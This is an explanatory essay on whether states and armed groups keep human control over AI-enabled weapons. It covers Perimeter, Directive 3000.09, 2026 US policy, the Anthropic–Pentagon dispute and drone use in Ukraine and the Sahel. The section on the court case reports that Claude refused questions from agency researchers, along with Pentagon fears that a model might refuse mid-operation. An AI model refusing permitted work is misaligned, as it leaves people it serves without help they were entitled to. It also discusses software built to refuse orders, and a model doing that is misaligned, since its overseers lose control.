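Perimeter was meant to ensure that killing the Soviet leaders would not prevent retaliation. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need an AI system with the same purpose, because faster and stealthier missiles leave a president less time to respond. Such a system could also reduce the danger of a false alarm. Leaders who fear losing the ability to retaliate may feel forced to launch as soon as a warning arrives, but if they know that retaliation will happen anyway, they can wait to see whether any missiles land. In Nicholas Thompson's 2009 *Wired* article, former Soviet officials described Perimeter as a way to restrain hasty leaders.

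That benefit depends on the machine never mistaking an accident or an earthquake for an attack. There is no data from real nuclear wars to teach it the difference, so any AI system would have to train on simulated data. Perimeter may have been safer than a system that launches on warning, because it waited for explosions on the ground instead of relying on satellites. A leader with second-strike capability can wait without relying on such a machine, but a country without that capability may be tempted to automate.

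Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs wargames about nuclear crises with human players, says in Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* that players who feared losing all contact with their forces often wanted to automate the launch completely. The games are short and stressful, and players seldom explained how such a system would work, so their choices are better evidence of what people want under pressure than of what a government would build.

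Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation can also make a nuclear threat more effective. In their imaginary scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO responds with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version, people control the launch, while in the other, an AI system launches automatically if Russia's sensors detect NATO missiles or aircraft. Automation might make the threat easier to believe because fear of the consequences wouldn't stop the launch, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw away the steering wheel to show they can't swerve.

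| | British public, September 2023 | British public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely? | Yes, by about 12 percentage points | Yes | No clear difference |
| Did it make people less willing to defy the threat? | Yes | No clear difference | Yes, by about 9 percentage points |

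The first group read that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence for the later groups because it might have exaggerated the effect. Oddly, automation made members of Parliament more willing to back down but did not make them think nuclear use was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less certain of their estimates, or thought that giving in to a machine would be easier to explain to voters.

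All three groups answered questions about an imaginary crisis, which is very different from actually deciding whether to defend an ally. The scenario also involved a threat made to protect a conquest, so it does not show whether a system like Dead Hand would deter a nuclear attack on its owner. At most, the results support the conclusion that automation might give an aggressor a modest advantage.

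In the first experiment, automation also raised people's estimates of the risk of an accidental Russian nuclear strike by more than 13 percentage points. The members of Parliament saw no clear difference in that risk. An aggressor might welcome the fear of an accident, since it gives the other side another reason to back down. But the danger is real for both sides, because false readings like those of 1983 could trigger the launch even if NATO had done nothing.

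A real government would also have to convince its opponents that the machine existed and was switched on. In the experiment, people read that British and American intelligence had confirmed it. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that in practice no state is likely to show its enemy the source code, and that a government could get some of the benefit by bluffing. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so the system could reassure Soviet leaders but could hardly deter Americans who did not know about it.

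## Why do states want to keep control over AI in combat, and what pulls them the other way?

Governments rarely give up control over force willingly. Perimeter, a Soviet system, could in theory have launched the country's missiles after all its leaders were dead, but its designers apparently still left the last decision to an officer in a bunker. However, "control" has two meanings, and a government may keep control in one sense while giving it up in the other.

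A state controls its forces if they attack when its leaders order them to, stay within the leaders' limits and stop when told to. A person controls a strike if they consider the particular target and approve the attack on it.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane and killed its pilot. They acted without Moscow's permission, while Nikita Khrushchev was looking for a way out of the crisis. People approved that strike, but the state did not control it. By contrast, if a president sends autonomous drones against three airfields for two hours and can recall them, the state keeps control even though nobody approves the individual strikes.

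### What leaders fear

The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz described war as the continuation of policy by other means. If he was right, force is useful only while leaders can direct it. A government that bombs its neighbour to win a concession must be able to stop once it gets one. If its drones hit a barracks two hours into a ceasefire, the neighbour may conclude that it was a trick.

Weapons can also attack their own side. In the Second World War, German submarines fired torpedoes that steered towards propeller noise and could home in on the submarine that fired them, so crews had orders to dive and keep quiet after firing. In Ukraine, a drone that looks for tanks could similarly attack its own side's, because both armies use the Soviet-designed T-72.

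Capturing a drone can help an enemy more than capturing a soldier, because software extracted from the drone may show how to fool every drone of that type. If the enemy can also alter the software on other drones, it might turn them against their owner. Requiring a person to approve each strike makes this harder, because corrupted software can't fire without that approval.

Leaders also worry about unauthorised attacks, and they have to answer for unlawful ones. In 2026 the Pentagon opened an investigation into a strike on an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab that killed an estimated 120 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. A government has to explain a strike like that whether an officer or a program picked the target.

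A person who approves each strike could help with all of these fears, but leaders can often reduce them in other ways.

| What leaders fear | What could help without approval of each strike | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The attack continues after an order to stop | A recall signal or a short time limit | The enemy jams the signal, or the limit is too long |
| The weapon hits its own side | An area with no friendly troops in it | The front line moves |
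| The enemy captures or subverts the weapon | Encryption and a self-destruct charge | One undiscovered flaw affects the whole fleet |
| An officer attacks without permission | Launch codes that the leadership holds back | Somebody with the codes disobeys |
| The attack is unlawful | A strict target profile in an area without civilians | Civilians arrive after launch |

Human approval of each strike is hardest to replace when the goal is to avoid killing civilians, because whether an attack is lawful can depend on who is standing next to the target. A government that mainly fears losing command of its forces therefore has less reason to require that approval than one that mainly fears killing civilians.

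Control can also stop a weapon from working when it is needed. In 1992 the political scientist Peter Feaver described an "always/never" dilemma for nuclear weapons. Leaders want the weapons always to work when they give the order and never to work otherwise, but a lock that prevents an unauthorised launch may also prevent an authorised one. Drones that need a signal from a person present a smaller version of the dilemma. They won't attack without permission, but an enemy can block authorised attacks by jamming the signal.

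### Soldiers can refuse orders

Some governments might delegate to machines to gain control. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of China's best armies, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. The leadership jailed him and used other commanders. A ruler who remembers such cases may trust an autonomous weapon more than a general, since the weapon has no conscience and can't join a coup on its own initiative.

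A ruler with autonomous weapons would depend on fewer people, but would still need programmers, technicians and someone to launch the weapons. A programmer or supplier might also design the software to refuse orders, a danger the Pentagon has recently taken very seriously.

### Pressures to delegate

Jamming is the most immediate reason to let a machine select targets, because it can cut the link between a weapon and its operator. Under US Directive 3000.09, a semi-autonomous weapon that loses this link must not start selecting new targets by itself. A unit whose drones keep losing contact therefore has to accept failed missions, find a better link or obtain a weapon that the Pentagon has approved as autonomous.

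A shortage of operators also pushes armies toward autonomy. A typical drone strike needs several people, and the Ukrainian and Russian armies hunt each other's drone crews. Russia has a specialised unit, Rubikon, for this. Autonomous weapons would let an army attack more targets with the crews it has left.

Some defences have to act faster than a person can decide. A missile that skims the sea at 300 metres a second may come over a ship's horizon about 25 kilometres away, which leaves the crew 83 seconds to respond. A missile flying at 850 metres a second leaves them 29 seconds, and if eight of these arrive together, an operator has less than four seconds for each. A rocket-propelled grenade fired at a tank from 100 metres away arrives in about a third of a second, too soon for anyone to approve the shot that intercepts it.

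This is a very good reason to automate the defence of ships and tanks, where the crew knows roughly what the weapon will fire at and where. It is a weaker reason to automate drones that look for trucks 50 kilometres away, because a person with a working link would usually have at least several seconds, and often minutes, to approve the strike.

A government that fears a rival may delegate strike decisions to AI even if it would prefer that neither side did. Suppose two rivals each score 3 if both require a person to approve every strike, and 2 if both delegate, because accidents become more likely. If only one delegates, it scores 4 because it can act faster, and the other scores 1. Each scores higher by delegating, whatever the other does, so both delegate and end up with 2 instead of 3.

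But suppose that delegating alone is worth only 2.5, because the machines sometimes hit friendly troops or embarrass the government. With these numbers, each side prefers to keep people in the loop if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will too. Reassurance can therefore work here, whereas in the first case each side would break its promise even if it knew the other was keeping its own.

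Nobody knows which case is closer to reality. Either way, states would struggle to reassure each other, because a rival can't see whether a drone's software waits for human approval. In the memorandum NSPM-11, the White House accuses unnamed competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but gives no evidence. American planners who believe this have less reason to hold back, as do planners elsewhere who believe the same about the United States.

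### What counts as appropriate judgment?

Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the mission, so the directive doesn't guarantee that a person will be kept in the loop. It also doesn't ban any type of autonomous weapon.

The directive requires senior civilian officials and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to review and approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before troops receive them. The main exemption covers defences against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle, if an operator supervises the defences and they don't target humans. The deputy secretary can also waive the review if the military need is urgent.

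The revision of January 2023 kept this approach. The Pentagon's announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), described the directive's core as unchanged. The text grew from 15 pages to 24, with ethical principles, a flowchart of the decisions officials have to make and a working group to oversee the process. Breaking Defense found no major new limits in it and reported that advocates and experts expected the extra guidance to be helpful. In *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, Klare (2023) wrote that the revision seemed designed to make deployment easier.

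These readings are compatible. A developer who knows exactly which tests a weapon must pass can get it approved sooner. Under the directive, leaders decide which weapons the armed forces may have and commanders decide where to use them, so the state's control is strong. The directive does much less to ensure that a person considers each target.

### American policy in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine for choosing targets without announcing it. The change became known in June, when Bloomberg News reviewed the document. According to Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times, the doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates each action. The Pentagon expects a shift to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the person on the loop. The doctrine cites the speed of war and adversaries' progress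 in AI as reasons American forces may need completely autonomous systems.

These passages come from a chapter on the future, so they are a forecast and don't authorise any weapon. In the same document, the Pentagon also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and holds commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks. In late June it announced new AI tools for commanders that would not select or strike targets autonomously. Still, a military that officially expects to need a capability has a good reason to start building it.

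NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on 5 June, also points towards faster adoption. The White House requires AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". A supervisor on the loop could satisfy that definition without approving anything in advance.

The memorandum is much stricter about outside interference with the state's control. It orders agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable a military AI system, prevent its use, or substantially change it without the government's approval. It also directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy. In an analysis published by Mondaq, lawyers took this to include companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

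The update to Directive 3000.09 was due by 3 September, but no new version appears to have been public by late November. An unpublished update may exist. Although both earlier versions were public, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without telling anyone outside. An unpublished directive would give the state all the control it wants over its own forces, but it couldn't reassure a rival.

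On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to build autonomous and robotic systems for the rest of the military. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, he said that war was changing faster than the Pentagon's procedures, and that cheap computing and commercial manufacturing had spread cheap precision weapons. He wanted both quality and quantity. The United States last created a new command in 2019, for space, so this is a serious commitment. But the command's role is to supply weapons, and the announcement didn't settle who would approve their strikes.

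Oversight has not kept up with these ambitions. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials responsible for ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach staff these principles had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026.

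Ten projects are too few to represent 300. Some were at an early stage, and they included tools for surveillance and planning as well as targeting. The principles also come from a 2021 memo, which is weaker than a directive. But the memo asks for "real-time monitoring", among other things, and monitoring is the human control that would remain if AI initiated the actions. It is not a good sign that some of the people building these systems don't know whether they will be monitored in real time.

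### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the American maker of the AI model Claude, shows most clearly that the Pentagon prioritises control over how it may use AI. The military had used Claude since 2024. In September 2025 it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses", according to Anthropic's court filing, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

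Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI models were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The company also held that people should make the final decision to use force. The first objection would no longer apply if the models became reliable enough, but the second could remain however much they improved.

The Pentagon said it didn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, but it refused to let a supplier set limits beyond the law. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* defends this position, arguing that officials who answer to the president and the public should decide how to fight a war, and that a company able to withhold its technology creates a risk even if it means no harm.

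Both positions make sense if the dispute was about the future. The Pentagon did not want to ask a company's permission in the middle of a war, and Anthropic did not want to rely on a statement of current intentions. The word "lawful" was also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each strike. Using an autonomous weapon that had passed its reviews could therefore count as lawful.

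Talks broke down in February 2026. The following month Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor. Anthropic pointed out that the Pentagon had also demanded continued access to Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That demand weakens the claim of an urgent danger, although an army may need time to replace even a tool it distrusts.

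Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. In August, federal judge Rita Lin in California found the designation under one law to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She ruled that the government had violated the company's right to free speech and permanently blocked that designation.

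On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage and similar interference by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person". The majority therefore saw no need to find hostile intent, but the dissenting judge thought the second law required it too.

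The majority relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and on Anthropic's objection to a possible operation as a breach of its terms. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the Pentagon feared loss of life if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and that the court found this fear reasonable. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals. The government had also dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after deployment.

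The Pentagon worried about what Feaver calls "always", because a model that refuses at the wrong moment can get soldiers killed. Anthropic worried about "never", because a model that carries out every order removes one obstacle to a mistaken or unlawful attack. The Pentagon could have avoided the first danger by buying a different model, as Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court in May, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). It could have done so without the supply-risk designation, which also affects what other contractors may use.

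On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected it to grant the rehearing because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. For now, one designation is blocked and the other is in force. Neither court has ruled on whether an autonomous weapon needs a person's approval to strike.

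The Pentagon and Anthropic disagree about what the restrictions were. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development (reprinted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Those restrictions are much broader than the two limits in Anthropic's filing. Michael may have meant the company's earlier or general terms, but if he meant its final offer, his account and the filing can't both be correct.

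### China's narrow definition

China has called for limits on autonomous weapons while defining them so narrowly that the limits would affect very little. At UN talks in April 2018, Chinese diplomats supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. They defined such a weapon as one that is lethal, works without any human intervention from start to finish, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills indiscriminately, and can learn to go beyond what people expect of it. This definition excludes a drone that hunts for tanks by itself if its operators can switch it off.

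The government was less specific in a December 2021 paper on military AI. It wrote that weapons should remain under human control but did not say that a person must approve each strike.

China has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is little wartime conduct to compare with these statements. In 2018 Zeng Yi, an executive at the state arms manufacturer Norinco, predicted that lethal autonomous weapons would be common by 2025. The following year Mark Esper, then the US defense secretary, said Chinese companies were selling drones they advertised as capable of fully autonomous lethal strikes. But the forecast, the advertising and the televised drone demonstrations don't show what the Chinese army allows its weapons to do.

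The Communist Party has an unusually strong interest in controlling its forces, because the army belongs to the Party and political officers serve alongside commanders. That interest could make the Party wary of any weapon that acts without orders, but it could also make obedient machines attractive, especially to leaders who remember General Xu. The Party's main concern is its own authority over the army, and it can keep that authority without having a person approve each target.

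### Russia's policy and its drones

Russia opposes a new treaty and wants each state to decide for itself what form human control should take. But its diplomats have said at the UN talks that, at a minimum, an operator or a higher-level control system should be able to intervene in an autonomous weapon's operation and switch it off.

Ukrainian investigators say the Molniya drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 had no antenna for contact with an operator. If they are right, nobody could have switched the drones off after launch, and Russia broke its own standard, even if a person had chosen the point the drones were flying to. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence claimed that another Russian drone, the V2U, could find and select targets by itself.

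The pressures of war seem to explain these drones better than Russia's declared policy does. Russia faces heavy jamming and has to protect its drone crews. Ukraine is under the same pressures and says it has been testing weapons that select their own targets, although its officials have repeatedly promised human control. Two armies in a single war are thin evidence, but they suggest that a peacetime promise of human control may not last long once the enemy starts jamming.

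### The Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons

States agree more about nuclear weapons. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use them. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar commitment, and in May 2024 an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to match it.

The statement is not a treaty, provides for no inspections and does not define human control. It leaves both countries free to use AI to detect attacks, find targets and recommend a response. A president who has six minutes to act on a computer's warning is formally in control, but may in practice follow the computer's recommendation. The statement also does not cover who approves strikes with conventional weapons.

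The Biden administration's 2024 guidance on AI in national security prohibited agencies from removing humans from decisions about using nuclear weapons. In a later memorandum, NSPM-11, the White House rescinded Biden's memorandum and its "associated guidance", which appears to include that prohibition. The published text of NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons, though it also orders a classified annex. The United States has not abandoned the idea, since Congress put a similar principle into law in December 2024 as a statement of policy. But a rival who compared the two memorandums might reasonably ask why the explicit ban was gone.

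Russia did not join the statement and has apparently made no comparable pledge about AI, although its doctrine leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. It is developing Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-armed torpedo that could travel thousands of kilometres. A person would presumably still order the launch, but might be unable to recall the weapon.

Biden and Xi gave up very little when they agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The pressures that push armies towards autonomous drones are much weaker for nuclear weapons, because a launch needs few operators and a state with second-strike capability doesn't have to respond within seconds. States also fear an unauthorised nuclear attack far more than an unauthorised drone strike. And although no leader wants to approve thousands of drone strikes personally, any national leader would want to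 make the decision to start a nuclear war.

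## Would armed groups and terrorists want the same control?

Governments want control over force partly because they can lose so much in a war. Some non-state actors (armed groups, terrorists and criminal organisations) have less to lose, and so would more readily let a machine choose whom to kill. But a movement that collects taxes and runs a port also has a lot to lose, which makes it more like a government than like three people planning to attack a concert.

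Insurgents have for decades used mines and pressure-plate bombs, which select their own victims, so they were clearly willing to kill people they had not chosen. In 2012 the Taliban, who were then fighting the Afghan government, claimed that their fighters set off every mine by remote control and only against military targets, but United Nations investigators kept recording civilian deaths from pressure-plate bombs. The Taliban apparently thought that claiming human control would help their reputation, but did not value that control enough to give up the bombs.

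### What each kind of group has to lose

| | Loss if the weapon hits the wrong target | Who can punish it | Gain from escape or anonymity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group that governs territory | Popular support, ceasefires and deals with other states | Any enemy able to bomb its ports, offices and leaders | Usually small, because it wants the credit |
| Proxy of a state | Its sponsor's money and weapons | The victim, which may punish the sponsor too | Large for the sponsor, smaller for the proxy |
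| Criminal organisation | Profits, if the government cracks down | Police, courts and rivals | Large, except towards rivals it wants to frighten |
| Small cell seeking mass casualties | Little, unless it wants public sympathy | Police, if its members survive | A chance to attack again |

The Houthis, who govern much of northern Yemen, began attacking ships in the Red Sea in late 2023. They said their targets were ships linked to Israel, and later also to the United States and Britain. In March 2024 one of their missiles hit the *Huang Pu*, a Chinese-owned tanker, just after they had reportedly promised China safe passage. A weapon that attacked any large ship it found would make such mistakes more often. The Houthis also needed to be able to stop their attacks. In May 2025, after seven weeks of American bombing, they agreed to leave American ships alone, a promise they could not have reliably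 kept if they had no way to call off their weapons.

A proxy also has to consider its sponsor. In January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan, and the United States blamed Iraqi militias supported by Iran. Two days later Kataib Hezbollah, the main suspect, announced it was suspending attacks on American forces, reportedly under Iranian pressure. The United States still bombed more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, including some that Iran's Revolutionary Guards used. A sponsor in Iran's position wants a proxy that can hold back, but it also wants to deny responsibility, which gives it a reason to supply weapons without inquiring closely into how they are used.

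Killing the wrong person can harm a criminal organisation's business. In March 2023 gunmen in the Mexican border city of Matamoros kidnapped four Americans, apparently by mistake, and two of them died. Within days, police found five men tied up beside a letter in which a faction of the Gulf Cartel apparently apologised and handed the men over.

The claim that non-state actors need less control is strongest for a small cell that wants to kill as many strangers as possible. Such a cell may not care which people in a crowd the weapon selects, and members who hope to survive would benefit from a weapon that strikes after they have left. But some organisations that seek mass casualties object to killing particular groups of people. In 2005 Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's second-in-command, warned the leader of its Iraqi branch that killing Shia civilians and beheading hostages were reducing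 its support among ordinary Muslims.

Threats of punishment work less well against a cell whose members expect to die. DIIS's *Non-state armed groups in the sky* points out that the international system of deterrence was designed around states, and that sanctions and travel bans usually have less effect on armed groups. A group with territory still has things an enemy can bomb, but such a cell has almost nothing, so a government can deter it mainly by making the attack likely to fail.

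To control their followers, leaders of secret organisations have to send orders and check what people are doing, but every message gives the police another chance to find them, as the political scientist Jacob Shapiro described in *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013). An autonomous weapon needs no messages after launch and can't become an informer. Such a leader, like a ruler who doesn't trust his generals, might therefore gain control over the group's violence by giving up human approval of each strike.

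### What groups have done with drones

Islamic State was the first non-state actor to use armed drones on a large scale. In the Iraqi city of Mosul, it flew 300 drone missions in one month, about a third of them armed, according to *Democratizing Harm* (Kreps, 2021). People piloted these drones, which were small commercial quadcopters costing about $650 each. In 2016, one of the group's drones killed two Kurdish fighters and wounded French soldiers. An American special operations commander said the "killer bees" hurt morale and gave Islamic State a tactical advantage, but the group still lost Mosul in 2017.

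On the night of 5 January 2018, 13 homemade drones flew towards two Russian bases in Syria, ten towards the Khmeimim air base and three towards the naval base at Tartus. Russia's defence ministry said its forces had shot down seven and taken over the other six electronically, without casualties or damage. DFRLab's *#PutinAtWar* reports that the ministry also showed maps of routes it claimed to have downloaded from captured drones. If the maps were genuine, people had chosen the destinations beforehand and nobody needed to steer the drones.

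A deputy defence minister gave a different account that October. DW's *Russia says US helped drones target Russians* (2018) quotes him as saying that the drones switched to manual control when they encountered Russian jamming. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but neither describes a weapon that selected its own target.

The Houthis' long-range drones also generally fly to points that people have programmed. In January 2022 the Houthis attacked fuel tankers and the airport in Abu Dhabi with drones and missiles, killing three people. Pacific Forum (2024) cites the attack as an example of how a group with few resources can threaten a country's infrastructure. In July 2024 a Houthi drone killed a man in Tel Aviv, and Israel bombed the Yemeni port of Hudaydah the next day.

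Piloted drones can also help a group surprise its enemy. Divergent Options' *An Assessment on State Sponsorship, Drones and the Expanded Capabilities* (2025) notes that Hamas used drones to disable sensors on Israel's border during its attack on 7 October 2023. The sensors stood in known places, so the drones did not have to find anything by themselves.

Evan Ellis of the US Army War College writes in War on the Rocks that criminal groups in Latin America have used drones against the state, one another and the local population. Drones carrying explosives wounded two police officers in the Mexican state of Michoacán in April 2021. In August 2025, a drone attack on a police helicopter in Colombia killed 13 officers. The authorities blamed dissidents from the former FARC guerrilla movement, who profit from the cocaine trade. People apparently piloted the drones in both attacks. Pacific Forum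 claims that drug cartels have adopted "AI-enabled" drones, but its example is a drone that carries drugs and weapons across borders. That doesn't show that any cartel's drone chooses whom to attack.

The most detailed recent record comes from the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara. *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026) analyses 245 drone incidents in seven countries in and around the region between September 2023 and July 2026. In the first, JNIM, al-Qaeda's branch in the Sahel, dropped bombs on a militia camp in Mali. In March 2025, Islamic State's West African branch used a drone armed with grenades in an attack that killed 12 soldiers near Nigeria's border with Cameroon, according to Milnes and Lyammouri (2025).

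JNIM's recorded drone strikes rose from fewer than ten in 2024 to around 80 in 2025, according to an analyst at the conflict monitor ACLED quoted in The Guardian's *Côte d’Ivoire wary of jihadist threat in north* (2026). ADF Magazine, published by the US military's Africa Command, gives a total of nearly 60 attacks for 2025, which is lower than ACLED's figure for JNIM alone. The exact numbers are uncertain, but both sources report a steep rise.

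The largest launch took place on 11 March 2026, when the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a mostly Tuareg separatist group, sent about 25 drones in two waves against a military camp at Gao airport in Mali. A Russian air-defence system reportedly shot down 12, and satellite images taken the next day showed no major damage. The FLA used 18 pilots for the drones. Lyammouri and Milnes point out that the attack, which news reports called a swarm, does not meet NATO's definition, which requires drones to act autonomously and communicate in flight.

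Nobody appears to have verified an attack in which an armed group's drone searched for and selected its own target. A state carried out the best-documented autonomous attack, at Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. But an autonomous attack by an armed group in northern Mali might go unnoticed, because few independent investigators can get there to examine the wreckage.

### Why groups still use pilots

Jamming pushed Ukraine and Russia towards autonomy, but most armed groups have faced much less of it. In the Sahel, defenders used counter-drone systems in only ten of the 245 incidents. A group whose piloted drones usually get through has little reason to make them autonomous.

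When defenders use jammers, an armed group can look for a control link that is harder to jam. In April 2026 the FLA sent two drones against an army position near Aguelhok in Mali. Both drones reached it despite reported jamming, but only one exploded. Lyammouri and Milnes think the drones may have trailed fibre-optic cables.

A group with plenty of volunteers can also obtain human guidance fairly easily. A suicide bomber can recognise a target, find a way around an unexpected checkpoint and turn back if the target has left. An autonomous weapon would have to do these things reliably without the months of testing that an army could give it.

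Armed groups often have few drones to waste on mistakes. JNIM mostly uses reusable drones that drop bombs and return. A drone that explodes on the wrong truck is a bigger loss to such a group than to Russia.

Groups also use footage of their attacks for propaganda. The FLA has published footage in which its pilots follow a target as it moves for cover and hit it a second time. A drone without a link can't send back footage, and the group may not learn what the drone hit.

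Some of these reasons may weaken. Governments in the region may buy better jammers or kill more of the pilots, and a state sponsor could supply ready-to-use autonomous weapons. Commercial software might also make autonomous targeting easy for people who could not develop it themselves. But Lyammouri and Milnes expect groups in the Sahel to respond to better defences with more fibre-optic drones, larger attacks, more skilled pilots and closer coordination with fighters on the ground. They do not list autonomous targeting among the responses.

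### Will autonomous weapons spread widely?

Some analysts think armed groups will inevitably acquire autonomous weapons. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that once suitable software exists, it will inevitably spread worldwide and anyone will be able to convert a civilian drone (Russell 2022, in *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*). Kreps makes a similar argument by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. A nuclear bomb requires rare materials, a lot of money and specialised knowledge, and the states that have these guard them closely. By contrast, companies and universities develop most AI for civilian purposes, publish some of it and keep making it cheaper. She also expects AI to make skilled tasks such as sniping easier, which would help groups with few trained people.

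The spread of piloted drones supports part of this argument. In late 2025, Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* counted at least nine African countries where armed groups had used drones in conflict. In Myanmar, groups fighting the military government build and modify their own drones. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026) attributes the rapid spread there to commercial parts, freely available knowledge, improvised production and informal networks through which groups share what they learn. In the Sahel, one group has sometimes adopted another's technique within two months.

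Other analysts stress the changes an organisation must make to use a technology well. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argued that the spread of a military innovation depends on its cost and on how much its users must change to adopt it. Suicide bombing costs very little, yet some established groups, such as the Basque separatists of ETA, never adopted it.

Lyammouri and Milnes estimate that the Gao attack required about 8,600 hours of training, 180 practice drones and a support team of roughly 54 people. If so, the FLA may have started preparing in July 2024, when it was still carrying out its first simple drone attacks. The estimates extrapolate from Ukrainian training data, with adjustments for local conditions, so they could be far off, but they suggest that an attack lasting a few minutes may take a lot of preparation.

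The two researchers conclude that a shortage of drones, rather than a lack of skill, probably prevents these groups from doing more damage. Ukraine made an estimated 2.2 million drones in 2024, and an armed group would need its own industry or a state sponsor to approach that number. When the FLA and JNIM attacked the Malian town of Kidal in April 2026, the FLA's footage showed only four drone strikes.

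Autonomy could reduce the need for pilots and training but would not give a group more drones, so if Lyammouri and Milnes are right, it would help a large insurgent group less than Kreps's argument suggests. It could help a small cell more, since a cell needs only one attack to succeed and may have no trained pilot. But such a cell is less able to develop and test the weapon on its own.

So far, the groups with the least reason to want control over their weapons also seem the least able to build weapons that work without it. That could change quickly if someone else did the difficult development work and the results became easy to obtain. Piloted drones have spread widely, as expected. Russell's 2022 prediction about autonomous weapons has not come true in any verified case, but he set no date, so it may still prove correct.

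### How a third party could start a war

A small group that cannot defeat a powerful state might try to get another state to fight it. In a catalytic war, a third party's attack draws two states into fighting each other while the third party escapes harm. During the Cold War, strategists mainly feared that a small nuclear power would provoke a war between the United States and the Soviet Union, according to the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*. No catalytic nuclear war happened, and many people considered the idea unworkable.

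Johnson (2021) argues in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* that new technology makes catalytic nuclear war more plausible. His scenarios mostly involve hacking or false information, such as a fake report that a rival is moving its mobile missile launchers. An anonymous drone attack could start such a war only if the victim blamed the wrong state, disbelieved its denials and attacked it before better evidence arrived, and the accused state then struck back.

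Suppose, for illustration, that each of these has a 0.3 chance of happening in normal times, given that the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all four is then 0.3⁴, or about 0.8 per cent. If a crisis doubles each chance to 0.6, the chance of all four rises to about 13 per cent, sixteen times as high. The danger is greatest if leaders have only minutes to decide, nuclear forces are on alert, or officers in the field already have permission to launch.

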